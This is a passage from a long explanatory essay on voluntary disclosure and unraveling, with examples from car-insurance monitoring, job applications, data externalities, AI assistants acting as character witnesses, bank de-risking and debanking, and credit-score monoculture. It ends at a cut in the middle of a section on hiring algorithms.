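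The people who joined were safer drivers to begin with, as the theory predicts, and they also drove more safely while the device was in the car. Jin and Vasserman compared each driver's claims during and after monitoring, using unmonitored drivers over the same period to account for other trends. They estimate that drivers were about 30 percent safer while monitored. This improvement explains 64 percent of the gap between the two groups during monitoring, and the rest reflects who chose to join. Scores still predicted claims after the device was removed. The fifth of drivers with the best scores were 60 percent safer than unmonitored drivers, and the fifth with the worst were 40 percent riskier.

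But the chain barely started, because only about 10 to 20 percent of new customers completed the programme. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average driver would have paid $93 to avoid being monitored, which covers the loss of privacy, the effort of driving carefully and the bother of deciding. The rewards were not large by comparison. Monitored drivers got an average discount of 7 percent when they renewed, or about $44 on the average six-month premium of $632.

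More importantly, refusing monitoring did not raise a driver's price, because the insurer offered the same basic price to people who joined and people who didn't. If it had added a surcharge for refusing, drivers could have gone to a competitor. In the three states where Jin and Vasserman modelled competition, no competitor offered monitoring until late 2016. The ten drivers in the example, however, had no other insurer to go to.

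The insurer also didn't penalise people who left the programme early. Of those who started, 27 percent didn't finish, and nearly all of these left during a grace period in which the insurer told them what discount to expect. The insurer would have had little reason to penalise them, because their claims were close to those of people who never joined, even though the logic of unraveling implies that leaving after seeing the forecast should be a very bad sign.

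The change in driving complicates the claim that drivers as a group gain nothing in return for lost privacy. Suppose the device makes each of the ten drivers 30 percent cheaper to insure and the insurer passes on the saving. All ten then disclose, because even the $1,000 driver would rather bear $850 ($700 in premiums and $150 in lost privacy) than pay $1,000. Total premiums fall by $1,650 and lost privacy comes to $1,500, so the group gains $150, although the five most expensive drivers are still worse off. This example probably overstates the device's benefit. The 30 percent applied only while drivers were being monitored, and Jin and Vasserman warn that people who stayed out may be less able to improve.

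Jin and Vasserman estimate a small net benefit from monitoring. NBER's *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021), a summary from the US research organisation that circulated their paper, puts it at about $13 per driver per year, after allowing for customers' dislike of monitoring and the profits that competitors lost when their safest customers left. About two-thirds of the gain came from safer driving. The insurer chose to monitor drivers partly because competitors couldn't see the scores, so it could undercut those competitors on safe drivers and still earn a good margin. Jin and Vasserman calculate that a rule forcing it to share the data would lead it to monitor fewer people. They count this as a loss, though someone who cares more about privacy than they assume the average driver does might count it as a benefit.

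Monitoring has grown since then. Consumers' Checkbook's *Should You Give Up Your Privacy to Save on Auto Insurance* cites a 2021 survey by the research company J.D. Power in which 16 percent of drivers said they were enrolled in such a programme, double the share five years earlier. AI Frontiers wrote in June 2026 that more than 21 million US drivers voluntarily share driving data with insurers. The country has well over 200 million licensed drivers, so that is a tenth of them at most. The two figures must count different things, so they don't show whether the share has risen since 2021. Neither includes the driving data that some carmakers have sold without telling owners.

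These numbers are far from full disclosure. In a 2014 newspaper article quoted in *Information unraveling and limited depth of reasoning* (Benndorf, Kübler and Normann, 2025), the economist George Akerlof suggested that drivers who refuse a "black box" may eventually be unable to get insurance at all. That has not happened in the United States. The growth might not be unraveling, since Consumers' Checkbook attributes part of it to rising premiums, which make any discount more attractive. A driver whose premium has gone up can't easily tell whether the cause is higher repair costs or safer drivers leaving the unmonitored group.

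### Silence in the laboratory and on job applications

Laboratory experiments can show where the chain of disclosures stops, because the experimenters know what everyone is hiding. *Privacy concerns, voluntary disclosure of information, and unraveling* (Benndorf, Kübler and Normann, 2015) reports an experiment in which participants played workers who could pay to reveal their productivity. Workers who revealed it received a wage equal to their productivity, minus the fee, while the others each received the average productivity of those who stayed silent. This is the ten-driver example with wages in place of premiums.

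Benndorf's doctoral thesis, *Privacy and Economics*, describes the experiment, which had 204 participants in groups of six. In one version of the market, five of the six workers (83 percent) should have disclosed their productivity, but only 62 percent did. When the instructions described productivity as the worker's health and disclosure as buying a health certificate, the share fell to 53 percent, although no real health information was involved.

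In the health version, the most productive worker disclosed 85 percent of the time and the second least productive only 32 percent. The most productive worker gained by disclosing even if everyone else stayed silent. The second least productive worker gained only if more productive workers disclosed, so she had to predict what they would do, which depended on what they predicted about one another. Many participants apparently did not reason that far, or doubted that the others would.

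In a 2025 experiment, Benndorf and colleagues removed the need for this reasoning in some groups. Participants in those groups had five minutes in which they could see one another's current choices and change their own as often as they liked. The researchers also varied the fee for disclosing. The table shows how many of the five workers who should have disclosed did so.

| | Others' choices hidden | Others' choices visible |
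|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure costs 100** | 55% | 67% |
| **Disclosure costs 28** | 78% | 95% |

When the fee was 100, the top worker could stop the chain by staying silent, because nobody below would then gain by disclosing. When it was 28, the top three workers gained by disclosing regardless of what the others did. Disclosure was nearly complete when the fee was low and everyone could see it happening. However, each condition had only 10 to 12 groups, and the effect of the fee is statistically clearer than the effect of visibility.

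In both experiments, a computer paid silent workers exactly what they were worth on average, but real employers have to work out what silence means. Lane and Zhou (2022, *Failure of unravelling theory?*) tested whether they do by sending 12,301 fictitious applications to real job advertisements in Britain between 2019 and 2021. British universities grade degrees as first class, upper second, lower second or third. Some applications stated the grade, and others mentioned only the degree. In theory, employers should assume that anyone who omits the grade got a third.

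Applicants who left out their grade got significantly more positive responses than those who listed a third, and did about as well as those who listed a middling grade. A first was the only grade that did statistically better than leaving the grade out, and that difference was only weakly significant. Lane and Zhou concluded that software that screens applications could not explain these results. They therefore advise graduates with poor grades to leave them out.

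An invitation to interview commits an employer to very little, and the employer can ask for the grade later. Leaving it out might hurt applicants more when employers decide on job offers. But recruiters read applications for a living, so they ought to be better than most people at noticing what is missing, and they still gave applicants who left it out the benefit of the doubt.

### When one person's data reveals another's

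In all of these cases, people who stay silent keep their secret at least in part, since others can only guess at it. Sometimes they can't keep it at all, because someone else's data reveals it. A man who uploads his DNA to find his ancestors also reveals a good deal about his brother. Economists call this a data externality. "Too Much Data", a paper by Daron Acemoglu and co-authors, argues that it makes people sell their data too cheaply and share too much of it.

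Suppose two brothers, Adam and Ben, have similar health risks. Adam would give up his medical privacy for $20, and Ben would want $100 for his. A company offers Adam $30 for his records and he accepts, which leaves him $10 better off. Adam's records also let the company work out 80 percent of what it wants to know about Ben. Ben loses $80 worth of privacy and receives nothing.

The company then offers Ben $25 for his own records. He has only $20 worth of privacy left to protect, so he accepts. He has now lost $100 worth of privacy for $25, which leaves him $75 worse off. Adam has gained $10, so together the brothers are $65 worse off than if neither had sold.

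Both brothers consented, and each sale benefited the person who made it. Someone who saw only the second sale would conclude that Ben values his privacy at no more than $25, though he originally wanted $100. Low prices for personal data are therefore weak evidence that people don't mind giving it up. In an experiment in Benndorf's thesis, participants who were willing to sell their Facebook data asked for about €21 on average. The data contained a lot of information about their friends, who got no share of the money.

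People care somewhat about this kind of harm when they can see it. King's Business School's *People less willing to share personal data when it risks others' privacy* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants asked for about €0.60 more for their data if selling it would cost another participant €2 on average. They weighed the other person's loss about 30 percent as heavily as their own. If Adam did the same, he would add $24 to his price for Ben's $80 loss and turn down the company's $30. But Adam knows whom he would hurt, while a driver who installs a monitor doesn't know which strangers it will make look worse.

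In unraveling, the $500 driver can avoid the penalty for silence by disclosing, but in a data externality, Ben can't undo Adam's sale, and what he does with his own records hardly matters any more. Unraveling and data externalities can also reinforce each other, because people whose secrets have mostly leaked lose little by disclosing the rest, and their disclosure puts pressure on anyone who is still silent.

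### AI assistants as character witnesses

An essay in AI Frontiers argues that AI could spread unraveling from driving and credit to nearly everything else. People already give AI assistants access to their messages, calendars, medical records and bank accounts because this makes the assistants more useful. An assistant that has watched someone for years could vouch that they are reliable at work, honest about money or committed to their partner. The essay predicts that this will start small, perhaps with contractors who want to confirm their claims about past projects. Once the people with the best assessments begin to share them, everyone else comes under pressure to do the same.

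The essay attributes the lack of unraveling so far to two frictions. Proving things about oneself takes effort, such as getting a reference from a former employer, and recipients often can't check what they are told. AI would clearly reduce the effort, since a user could produce an assessment with one click. The laboratory results suggest that this matters, particularly if a job site also tells applicants how many of their competitors have attached one. Peppet discusses another obstacle, that a person may be silent because they don't have the information. AI would remove it, because once nearly everyone has an assistant, a landlord can assume that any applicant could have produced an assessment.

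Some of the obstacles that limited the use of driving monitors would remain. Many people dislike being watched, and an account of their whole character would bother them more than a record of their braking. Competition would still protect people who refuse to disclose, as long as some landlords and employers don't ask. AI would not by itself make recipients suspicious of people who withhold information, although software that reads applications could apply that suspicion more consistently than Lane and Zhou's recruiters did.

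AI's effect also depends on whether it reduces the effort of disclosing or the loss of privacy. Suppose the $150 in the ten-driver example was $130 of paperwork and $20 of lost privacy. If AI eliminates the paperwork, nine drivers disclose instead of six, but their combined loss falls from $900 to $180. If the $150 was all lost privacy, AI changes nothing. The most worrying case is one where the paperwork had been protecting people from a large loss of privacy. If drivers faced $350 of paperwork as well as $150 of lost privacy, nobody would disclose. Without the paperwork, six of them would, and the group would lose $900. Jin and Vasserman's $93 combines privacy with effort, so we can't use it to determine which of these cases is closest to the truth.

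Users would try to game such assessments. AI Frontiers expects some of them to use the assistant only when they are working, but argues that this would be hard to keep up and that recipients would give more weight to assessments that draw on more of a person's life. This answers only part of the problem, because a user could also keep a second account for anything embarrassing, tell the assistant about volunteer work that never took place, or try several assistants and share the most favorable assessment. The companies that make the assistants would have some incentive to produce favorable assessments, because their users can leave.

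A score can still be useful when people game it. In the driving data, people drove better while the device was in the car, but their scores still predicted their claims after it was removed. The insurer could check its scores against millions of dollars in later claims, but nobody keeps comparable records of who turned out to be a loyal friend, so an AI company would have trouble showing that its assessments of loyalty mean anything. Assessments are therefore more likely to become credible when they cover narrow matters with a clear outcome, such as whether a tenant pays the rent or a contractor finishes on time. If recipients don't believe an assessment, they have no reason to penalise people who don't provide one.

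AI Frontiers argues that privacy law can limit surveillance people haven't consented to but can't stop them from opting in. This is true of laws that rely on consent, for the reasons Peppet gives, but not of law in general. Legislators could forbid employers, insurers and landlords to ask for an AI assessment, though the best candidates would still offer theirs unprompted, just as the student's classmate volunteered her plans about children. Legislators could go further and forbid institutions to use the assessments. If the insurer had to ignore the driving device, all ten drivers would pay $550 and none of them would gain by installing it. US law already takes this approach to health insurers and genetic information.

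A rule against using information works best when someone can check that it is followed. In all 22 states that Jin and Vasserman studied, car insurers must publish their pricing rules, so a regulator could see whether an assessment affected the price. A landlord choosing among six applicants publishes no such rules, so it might be easier to regulate the AI companies instead. An assessment is worth more than an applicant's own account only if a company vouches for it, so a law that barred companies from certifying their users' characters would remove most of its value. Users could still ask their assistants for a flattering paragraph. But the law would also stop people like Joan from using an assistant to prove that a bad record is misleading.

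Dating would be much harder to regulate. AI Frontiers predicts that people will ask potential partners to share their assistant's assessment of them before agreeing to meet, and that those who refuse will have fewer people to choose from. A law could stop companies from certifying anyone, but it could hardly forbid someone to turn down a date because the other person wouldn't share an assessment.

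## Why each institution monitors more and refuses more

Lenders, insurers and employers can look for information about people without waiting for them to volunteer it, and can turn away anyone whose record worries them. Many do both because of competition and because they face penalties for accepting a bad customer but not for refusing a good one.

### A hundred borrowers and two lenders

Suppose 100 people want a loan. Ninety will repay, earning the lender $150 each, and ten will default, costing the lender $1,000 each. Lenders A and B don't screen anyone and split the borrowers evenly, so each has 45 who repay and five who default. Each lender earns 45 × $150 − 5 × $1,000 = $1,750.

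A then starts reading applicants' bank records and can tell from them who will default. It keeps its 45 good borrowers and earns $6,750, before the cost of screening. The five people it rejects go to B, which now has 45 good borrowers and all ten bad ones. B loses $3,250, although it hasn't changed how it lends. This is adverse selection, the tendency of riskier customers to end up with whichever institution knows least about them.

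To break even by raising its prices, B would need about $72 more from each borrower who repays, but those borrowers would then move to A and leave B with the ten who default. B therefore has to screen borrowers or leave the market.

Once both lenders screen, each earns $6,750 minus the cost of screening, and the ten bad risks can't borrow from either. Both lenders gain as long as screening costs each of them less than $5,000, unlike in the earlier payoff table, where monitoring left both worse off. They gain because the bad borrowers leave the market instead of moving to a competitor. If those ten would have defaulted, being refused may have spared them some trouble.

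But real screening makes mistakes. Suppose it flags all ten bad borrowers and also 20 of the 90 good ones, people like Joan Petrie whose record makes them look worse than they are. If both lenders rely on it, each lends to 35 people and earns $5,250, still three times what it earned before anyone screened. Turning away a good borrower costs a lender only $150, while accepting a bad one costs $1,000, so a lender earns the most by refusing any group in which more than about 13 percent will default, even if 85 percent would repay.

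### How fear of a rival starts a race

Suppose instead that screening costs each lender $6,000 a year. A lender that screened alone would earn $750, less than the $1,750 it earns when neither screens, so neither wants to start. But if A already screens, B would earn $750 by screening too and lose $3,250 by not screening, so B screens. It is therefore an equilibrium for both lenders to screen, and also for neither to. Both lenders prefer that neither screens, but they could get stuck screening.

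Two lenders may both screen just because each fears that the other will. Suppose each has to commit for the year before it knows what the other will do. A lender that screens earns $750 either way. One that doesn't screen earns $1,750 if its rival doesn't either, but loses $3,250 if its rival does. A lender should therefore screen if it thinks there is more than a 20 percent chance that its rival will. Its rival can reason the same way, so each has more reason to screen if it thinks the other is worried.

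This is a race dynamic, and the safeguard the lenders give up is their customers' privacy. In other races, the safeguard could be a rule that an employee must read every refusal before it is sent, or a trial period for new software. People often describe competition between AI developers in the same way.

A race happens only if competitors can see the gains, or at least believe in them, and can copy whatever produced them. The American car insurer that Jin and Vasserman studied kept its driving scores to itself, and had an advantage for years without much of a race. There must also be no limit that applies to every competitor. If a law barred all lenders from reading bank records, neither A nor B would have to fear being the last to start.

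### Monitoring at work

Employers could come under similar pressure. If one warehouse starts tracking how fast its staff pack boxes, its slowest packers may look for jobs at one that doesn't. But some of its best packers may also leave because they resent being tracked, which would give the second warehouse less reason to copy the first.

The broadest evidence on how common such monitoring has become is a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published it in *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). "Algorithmic management" here means software that does part of a manager's job or helps with it. According to an OECD brief on the results, 90 percent of managers in the United States said their firm used at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79 percent across France, Germany, Italy and Spain,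 and 40 percent in Japan. The table shows how many managers said their firm used each type of tool.

| | Tools that instruct workers | Tools that monitor workers | Tools that evaluate workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | About 90% | About 90% | About 90% |
| **Four European countries** | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| **Japan** | 25% | 32% | 11% |

The definition includes software that only draws up a shift rota and tools that don't use AI, so a high figure doesn't mean that most firms watch their workers closely. But more than three-quarters of US managers said their firm had at least ten of the 15 tools. Only eight of the 15 instruct or evaluate workers, so a firm with ten must have at least two that monitor them. The monitoring tools include software that tracks workers' location, speed or fatigue, or the tone of their calls and emails.

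The survey recorded managers' opinions and did not measure output, so it does not show whether any of this raises output. Sixty percent of managers said the tools improved their decisions. They credited better information, faster decisions and more freedom to decide. A manager who gains all of these might well feel that her decisions have improved even if they haven't. Managers in the United States commonly thought the tools reduce bias, while those in Europe and Japan were more likely to see no effect or an increase.

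There is better evidence that monitoring can change behaviour, as it did among that car insurer's customers. But driving is easier to score than most jobs. A call centre that rewards short calls may shorten its calls but leave customers unhappy.

Employers may adopt these tools without good evidence that they work. Suppose a tool costs $200 a year per worker and raises the output of someone who produces $60,000 a year by 1 percent, or $600. The gain is three times the cost, but a manager could hardly distinguish it from ordinary variation in output. She would have just as much trouble discovering that the tool did nothing, so either way she has little to go on except the vendor's promises and her competitors' purchases.

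Much of the harm may fall on workers. Nearly two-thirds of the managers who used the tools had at least one concern about them. The most common, at 28 percent, was that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision. The software's logic was unclear to 27 percent, and the same share said that the software did not adequately protect workers' physical and mental health.

One survey is weak evidence of a race because it cannot show whether firms were reacting to each other. It provides more information about what slows adoption. Managers whose firms had not adopted the tools mentioned cost most often. The next most common reason was resistance from staff in every country except the United States, where it was a lack of skills.

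Shared limits may also affect how firms use software to manage workers. In Europe, almost as many firms use software to monitor workers as to instruct them, but only about half as many use it to evaluate them. Firms are also less likely to collect data on workers' health, location or conversations than on their hours and speed. The OECD suggests that regulation, attitudes and negotiation with workers could each help explain such gaps, but doesn't say how much each matters.

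### Penalties for one kind of mistake

Legal penalties, like competition, can lead institutions to refuse people. Even a bank with no competitors might turn away most of a group if the law punished it heavily for a single bad customer.

Suppose a bank earns $200 a year from an account. Each year there is a 0.1 percent chance that the customer turns out to be laundering money, which would cost the bank $500,000 in fines and legal fees. The expected cost is 0.001 × $500,000 = $500 a year, so the bank loses an average of $300 a year by keeping the account. If it has 1,000 such customers, it does best to refuse them all, turning away 999 lawful customers to avoid one criminal, even if it doesn't suspect any of the 999.

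An account that carried the same risk but earned $5,000 a year would be well worth keeping. Such penalties therefore push out small customers first, even if they are no riskier than large ones.

The bank also has no reason to count what the accounts are worth to its customers. Suppose the $500,000 exactly matches the harm that the money launderer does, and an account is worth $400 a year to each lawful customer beyond what they pay for it. Serving all 1,000 customers would earn the bank $200,000 and give the lawful ones $399,600 in value, for a total almost $100,000 greater than the harm. But the bank would bear the full cost and receive only a third of the benefit, so it still refuses them.

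The bank could check customers one by one. Say a thorough review costs $250 a year per customer and cuts the risk to 0.01 percent, which lowers the expected penalty to $50. Each customer would then cost the bank $300 and bring in $200, so it refuses everyone anyway. If software cuts the cost of the review to $100, the total falls to $150, and the bank keeps almost all its customers. Cheaper monitoring can therefore substitute for refusal, and the bank may watch everyone more closely but turn away fewer people.

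A competitor could make money by serving people whom a bank refused out of prejudice, but not by serving these customers, because every bank faces the same expected loss on them. Adverse selection can increase that loss. Imagine ten banks that share 10,000 of these customers, ten of whom are criminals. Nine of the banks drop them. Half of the lawful customers give up and use cash, but the criminals are more persistent and all apply to the last bank. Its applicants are about twice as likely to be criminals as before, so the expected cost of each account rises to about $1,000.

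*Understanding Debanking* (Anthony, 2026), a paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes how American law creates such incentives. Under the Bank Secrecy Act, banks must file a suspicious activity report when a customer does something out of the ordinary. They must also report cash transactions above $10,000. A transaction just below that level is one of the most common reasons for suspicion, because the customer may be trying to avoid the report.

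A restaurant owner might deposit about $9,600 in cash every Monday because that is what her restaurant takes in each week. Each suspicious activity report the bank files on her counts against her, and government examiners may ask the bank why she is still a customer. If she turns out to be a criminal, the bank could face a fine in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The law also forbids the bank to tell her that a report exists, so she may never get the chance to explain the deposits.

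Anthony calculates that the $10,000 threshold would be at least $86,000 today if it had kept up with inflation since Congress passed the act in 1970. Inflation has extended the rule to transactions of ever smaller real value without anyone having to decide to extend it.

### De-risking

Banks often respond to such incentives by de-risking, which means refusing or closing whole categories of accounts to avoid assessing customers one by one. Congress ordered the US Treasury to study the practice, and the Treasury published its De-risking Strategy in April 2023. According to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Treasury Publishes Study on De-Risking*, the strategy defines de-risking similarly and contrasts it with analysing and managing each customer's risks.

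According to Compliance Chief 360's *Treasury Issues 'De-Risking Strategy'*, the Treasury consulted banks, charities, money-transfer firms and the communities that rely on them, and concluded that profitability was the "primary factor" in banks' decisions. The law firm Davis Polk explains that profitability includes the bank's cost of checking customers in proportion to their risk. The Treasury found that de-risking had especially affected small and medium-sized money-transfer firms, charities that work in high-risk countries, and foreign banks that send few payments. Like the $200 account, such customers tend to need a lot of checking relative to the revenue they bring in.

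The Treasury's finding is consistent with an effect of one-sided penalties but doesn't prove that penalties are the main cause. "Profitability" can mean that a bank closed an account because it feared a fine or because hardly any money passed through it.

Thomson Reuters traces the problem in the United States to just after the September 2001 attacks, when banks began to see embassies, charities and money-transfer businesses as too risky or too expensive to check. It later spread to correspondent banking, in which a bank holds an account with a bank in another country so that it can make payments there. A small Caribbean bank, for example, needs a correspondent to make payments in dollars. If it loses its last one, a nurse in Texas may have no ordinary way to send money to her mother in the Caribbean.

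Researchers can count these links because most payment messages between banks travel through one network, SWIFT. *On the global retreat of correspondent banks*, by Tara Rice, Goetz von Peter and Codruta Boar, counted the banks that had exchanged payment messages between each pair of countries. Central Banking's *BIS research finds 20% drop in active correspondent banks* reports that the number fell by a fifth from 2011 and that almost every country lost some. Central Banking's *CPMI tracks further decline in correspondent banking* gives a later figure of 22 percent, with the largest losses in Latin America and the smallest in North America. Trade Treasury Payments, a trade publication, reports that about a quarter of the links had gone by 2022 and that the decline has since slowed.

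These numbers don't establish why banks withdrew. Dollar links fell by 23 percent between 2011 and 2017, compared with 15.5 percent for all currencies, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Basel* (2018). Fear of American penalties would explain the gap, but euro links also fell by more than the average, so that fear is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

A lost link also doesn't always mean a lost payment. Trade Treasury Payments notes that the total volume of cross-border payments kept growing, and that more of it passed through fewer large banks. The retreat was also uneven. The Paypers, a payments news site, reported that the average country in North America and Eastern Europe gained direct payment links with other countries in the year to June 2017. The harm probably falls mostly on places that had few links to begin with, where it hardly affects the global totals.

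For years, nobody accepted responsibility for these closures. According to Just Security, a law and policy website, Treasury officials attributed them to ordinary market forces, which only the banks and their customers could deal with, while the banks referred questions back to the Treasury. People might well behave this way if no one had designed the outcome, but also if someone had and preferred not to say so.

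### The review of nine large banks

A dispute over debanking, a popular term for banks closing or refusing accounts, has since produced more evidence of banks' reasoning. In August 2025 President Trump ordered federal regulators to investigate whether banks were refusing customers because of their politics, religion or lawful line of business. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, demanded documents from the nine largest of them.

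The OCC's preliminary findings on nine banks (2025) list nine sectors that banks restricted between 2020 and 2023 by refusing certain services or requiring extra approval. Most of the nine banks restricted finance for Arctic oil and gas, for coal, and for private prisons. Several restricted finance for firearms companies. The list also includes payday lenders, tobacco, adult entertainment, political campaigns, and digital assets such as cryptocurrencies.

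The OCC found that banks often based these restrictions more on how serving the industry would look than on financial or legal risk. One bank singled out sectors under "heightened media, activist, or political scrutiny". Another restricted activities that were legal but contrary to its values. Parts of one bank also gave extra scrutiny to individual customers that had experienced strikes or demonstrations, even if they had done nothing to cause them.

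The OCC released its final report in October 2026, after reviewing nearly 100,000 complaints and about 420,000 pages of documents. *Top regulator says big banks rejected customers over politics* (Brown, 2026) describes cases on both sides of American politics. PNC denied a media company a line of credit after employees raised concerns about its conservative owners. Capital One turned away a gun rights organisation and organisations that supported abortion rights. *Top U.S. banks dropped customers over political and religious views, regulator says* (CBS News) adds that WePay, a payment processor owned by JPMorgan, closed the accounts of several merchants who sold Trump-related goods. JPMorgan said it had corrected the problem and that WePay no longer operates.

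National Law Review's *OCC Final Report on Debanking Focuses on Subjective Risk Practices* reports that the restrictions may have fallen disproportionately on smaller businesses, and that banks made exceptions that preserved lucrative relationships. Both findings match the arithmetic of the $200 account. The exceptions also suggest that the banks were not acting purely on principle, which would have meant refusing the large customers too.

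The OCC acknowledged that it could not determine how common debanking was or what it cost customers. The Cato Institute's *What the OCC's Debanking Report Shows—and Leaves Unanswered* counted only about 13 cases of suspected political or religious debanking. The OCC did not claim to have listed every case, so dividing 13 by 100,000 complaints would not give a meaningful rate. But 13 cases are weak evidence that such discrimination is systematic.

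### Banks or government

Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, called the final report "irrefutable evidence" that the largest banks had discriminated against customers. By this account, the banks' own policies were at fault. But the president, in his order, had accused regulators of using their influence over banks to encourage debanking, and the law firm Winston & Strawn pointed out that the preliminary report did not discuss the regulators' role. The OCC, one of those regulators, used to examine banks for "reputation risk", the danger that bad publicity about a customer would harm the bank, until the current administration ended the practice.

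Anthony argues that government pressure explains most debanking. He distinguishes three kinds of account closure: those that stem from government action, those that a bank makes for its own business reasons, and those that target a customer's politics or religion. In one clear example of government pressure, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another bank regulator, wrote privately to banks telling them to "pause" all activity related to crypto-assets, and never gave them a date when they could resume. In another, a New York regulator urged banks and insurers in 2018 to reconsider their ties to the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun rights group.

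Anthony also cites a Reuters review of 8,361 complaints about closed accounts, of which only 35 contained the words "politics", "religion", "conservative" or "Christian". That count may understate how often politics or religion was the motive, because banks often don't say why they are closing an account, and customers can't complain about a motive they don't know of. The search could also have missed a Muslim customer who wrote only about Islam. Anthony reports that Muslims are more than twice as likely as the general public to have trouble with financial institutions, but he suspects that this has more to do with sending money to high-risk countries than with faith.

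Anthony's conclusion depends partly on his definitions. He classes a closure as governmental if the Bank Secrecy Act made the customer too expensive to serve, even if no official mentioned that customer. Closures by the bank that drops its $200 accounts would count. He acknowledges that the categories overlap. He bases his claim about "most" cases on the ones that became public, which may differ from the many that didn't.

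The banks' internal documents give some support to both sides. Townhall's *The Debanking Scandal Started in Washington, Not Wall Street* (2026), an opinion column, quotes a Wells Fargo review of a possible firearms client. The review warned that, with Biden as president, supervisors might press banks harder to stop lending to gun companies. Another bank cited "changing policymaker attitudes" when it stopped serving private-prison companies. Brown reports that after Trump returned to office, Bank of America tried to revive its relationship with a private-prison customer, though the risks to the bank's reputation had barely changed. If the bank had acted on its own values, a change of president should have made little difference.

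But a bank may anticipate pressure without having received any, and the government was not the only source of pressure. Anthony himself counts JPMorgan's 2019 withdrawal from private prisons as mainly the bank's own decision, made after protests outside its chief executive's apartment. The OCC's final report, as National Law Review summarises it, mentions shareholder resolutions and activist campaigns alongside scrutiny from Congress and from state and local officials. It says these pressures can snowball as banks try not to look out of line with their peers. JPMorgan agreed with the administration that years of regulatory scrutiny had made the industry too cautious, but a bank has an interest in saying so.

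### Whether anyone designed it

If the OCC is right, every restriction was deliberate, and a coal company that one bank refused can hold that bank responsible. But most of the largest banks excluded coal companies, and if each bank wrote its own policy and watched the others, nobody chose that combined result. The snowball the OCC describes would then be close to a race dynamic. The combined exclusion would be designed only if the banks had agreed on it, and banks can follow each other to stay in the mainstream without any agreement.

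Anthony's explanation covers both planned and unplanned exclusion. When a regulator tells many banks to stay away from an industry, it has chosen the combined result, so the result is not emergent even though each bank closes its own accounts. The crypto letters are the clearest example. With the Bank Secrecy Act, by contrast, Congress wanted banks to catch money launderers, and there is little sign that it wanted charities and migrants' families to lose access to payments. On the scale of design, this is a system that a state encouraged but did not plan.

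One of his cases falls in between. In 2015 the OCC ordered a bank to close the accounts of firms that sent money from the United States to Somalia, unless it could be reasonably sure that the money was legitimate. The bank could have done the checks and kept the accounts, but the checks would have cost more than the accounts were worth, so it closed them. Anthony calls this direct government debanking. The bank with the $200 accounts would have done the same if the regulator had merely raised the cost of its reviews.

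The government can therefore be to blame for a result that no one designed. Much of the de-risking of money-transfer firms and small foreign banks looks undesigned, while the pressure over crypto and the NRA looks at least partly designed. The coal and firearms cases are harder to classify. The law bars banks from disclosing much of what their examiners tell them, so the lack of a known written order to drop gun makers is only weak evidence that no one gave one.

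The exclusion was also far from complete. Anthony notes that Bank of America dropped only some gun manufacturers in 2018, and those could open accounts elsewhere. In 2023 and 2024, after states such as Florida passed fair-access laws, many of the nine banks replaced outright bans with "heightened" risk ratings and closer reviews. These banks may now accept a gun maker they would once have refused, but monitor its account more closely.

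## What happens when institutions rely on the same scores and algorithms

The gun makers that Bank of America dropped could bank elsewhere because other banks had decided differently. In the earlier example, ten lenders each refused 60 percent of applicants like Joan Petrie, but they decided independently, so nearly all of those applicants could find a loan somewhere. If the ten lenders instead buy the same score and refuse everyone below the same cut-off, they all refuse the same 60 percent, and an applicant who fails at one lender will fail at the other nine. The share of applicants who can't borrow anywhere rises from about 0.6 percent to 60 percent. No lender has become stricter, so a regulator who examined them one at a time would notice no difference.

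Even a partial overlap can cause much of this harm. Suppose a shared score rules out 20 percent of applicants at every lender, and each lender then independently refuses half of the rest. Each lender refuses 60 percent of applicants, as before, but just over 20 percent are now refused by every lender, nearly all of them because of the shared score.

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. The name comes from the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can destroy. Systemic rejection occurs when every institution a person applies to rejects them. Monoculture can cause this, but it can also happen when ten lenders independently and correctly conclude that someone won't repay.

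### Credit scores outside lending

The best-known shared tool is the credit score. According to *Mission Creep* (Wu and Nelson, 2022), a paper from the advocacy group National Consumer Law Center, FICO's formulas produce about 90 percent of the scores that American creditors use. These scores estimate how likely a borrower is to fall 90 days behind on a debt. Yet about 90 percent of landlords run credit checks on all prospective tenants, and they often automatically reject applicants with low scores. Forty-seven percent of employers look at credit reports for at least some positions, down from 60 percent in 2010 but up from 19 percent in 1996. Using credit data to screen tenants and job applicants is an example of function creep, the use of data or a system for something other than its original purpose.

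The credit score's value outside lending depends on the use. Insurers have the best case, because the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, found in 2007 that insurance scores based on credit history predict claims. For renting, Wu and Nelson report that no quantitative study shows that credit reports or scores predict a successful tenancy. For employment, they cite two psychologists who found no relationship between credit reports and job performance, and a TransUnion official who said the bureau had no research showing one. Wu and Nelson campaign against these uses, but the credit bureaus could rebut their claims about the evidence by publishing one good study.

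Institutions that share a record also share its mistakes. The Federal Trade Commission found that 5 percent of consumers had an error on a credit report serious enough to make a lender refuse them or charge them more. If five institutions kept separate records, each with an independent 5 percent error rate, the chance that all five would be wrong about a given person would be about 3 in 10 million. If they all consulted one record with that error rate, the chance would be 1 in 20.

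American institutions fall somewhere between these extremes. The Congressional Research Service's *Consumer and Credit Reporting, Scoring, and Related Policy Issues* (2024) explains that one person may have many scores because scoring firms buy data from different bureaus, predict different things and weigh the same facts differently. Lenders also don't have to report to every bureau. If Joan's loan company reported her missed payments to only one bureau, a landlord who buys from another wouldn't see them. But if all three big bureaus have them, they will probably count against her under almost any formula, so the institutions she deals with share data more than they share an algorithm.

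The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets people dispute errors in their credit reports, but they may not have this right for every score that institutions use. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, reviewed 49 consumer scores. It chose them from several types, including some that the act may not cover, and recommended that Congress consider further protections.

### How a more accurate tool can lead to worse hiring

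Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that sharing even a good tool can do harm. In their model, two firms take turns, in random order, hiring one person each from the same pool. Each firm chooses between its own evaluator, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, and an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. On its turn, a firm hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

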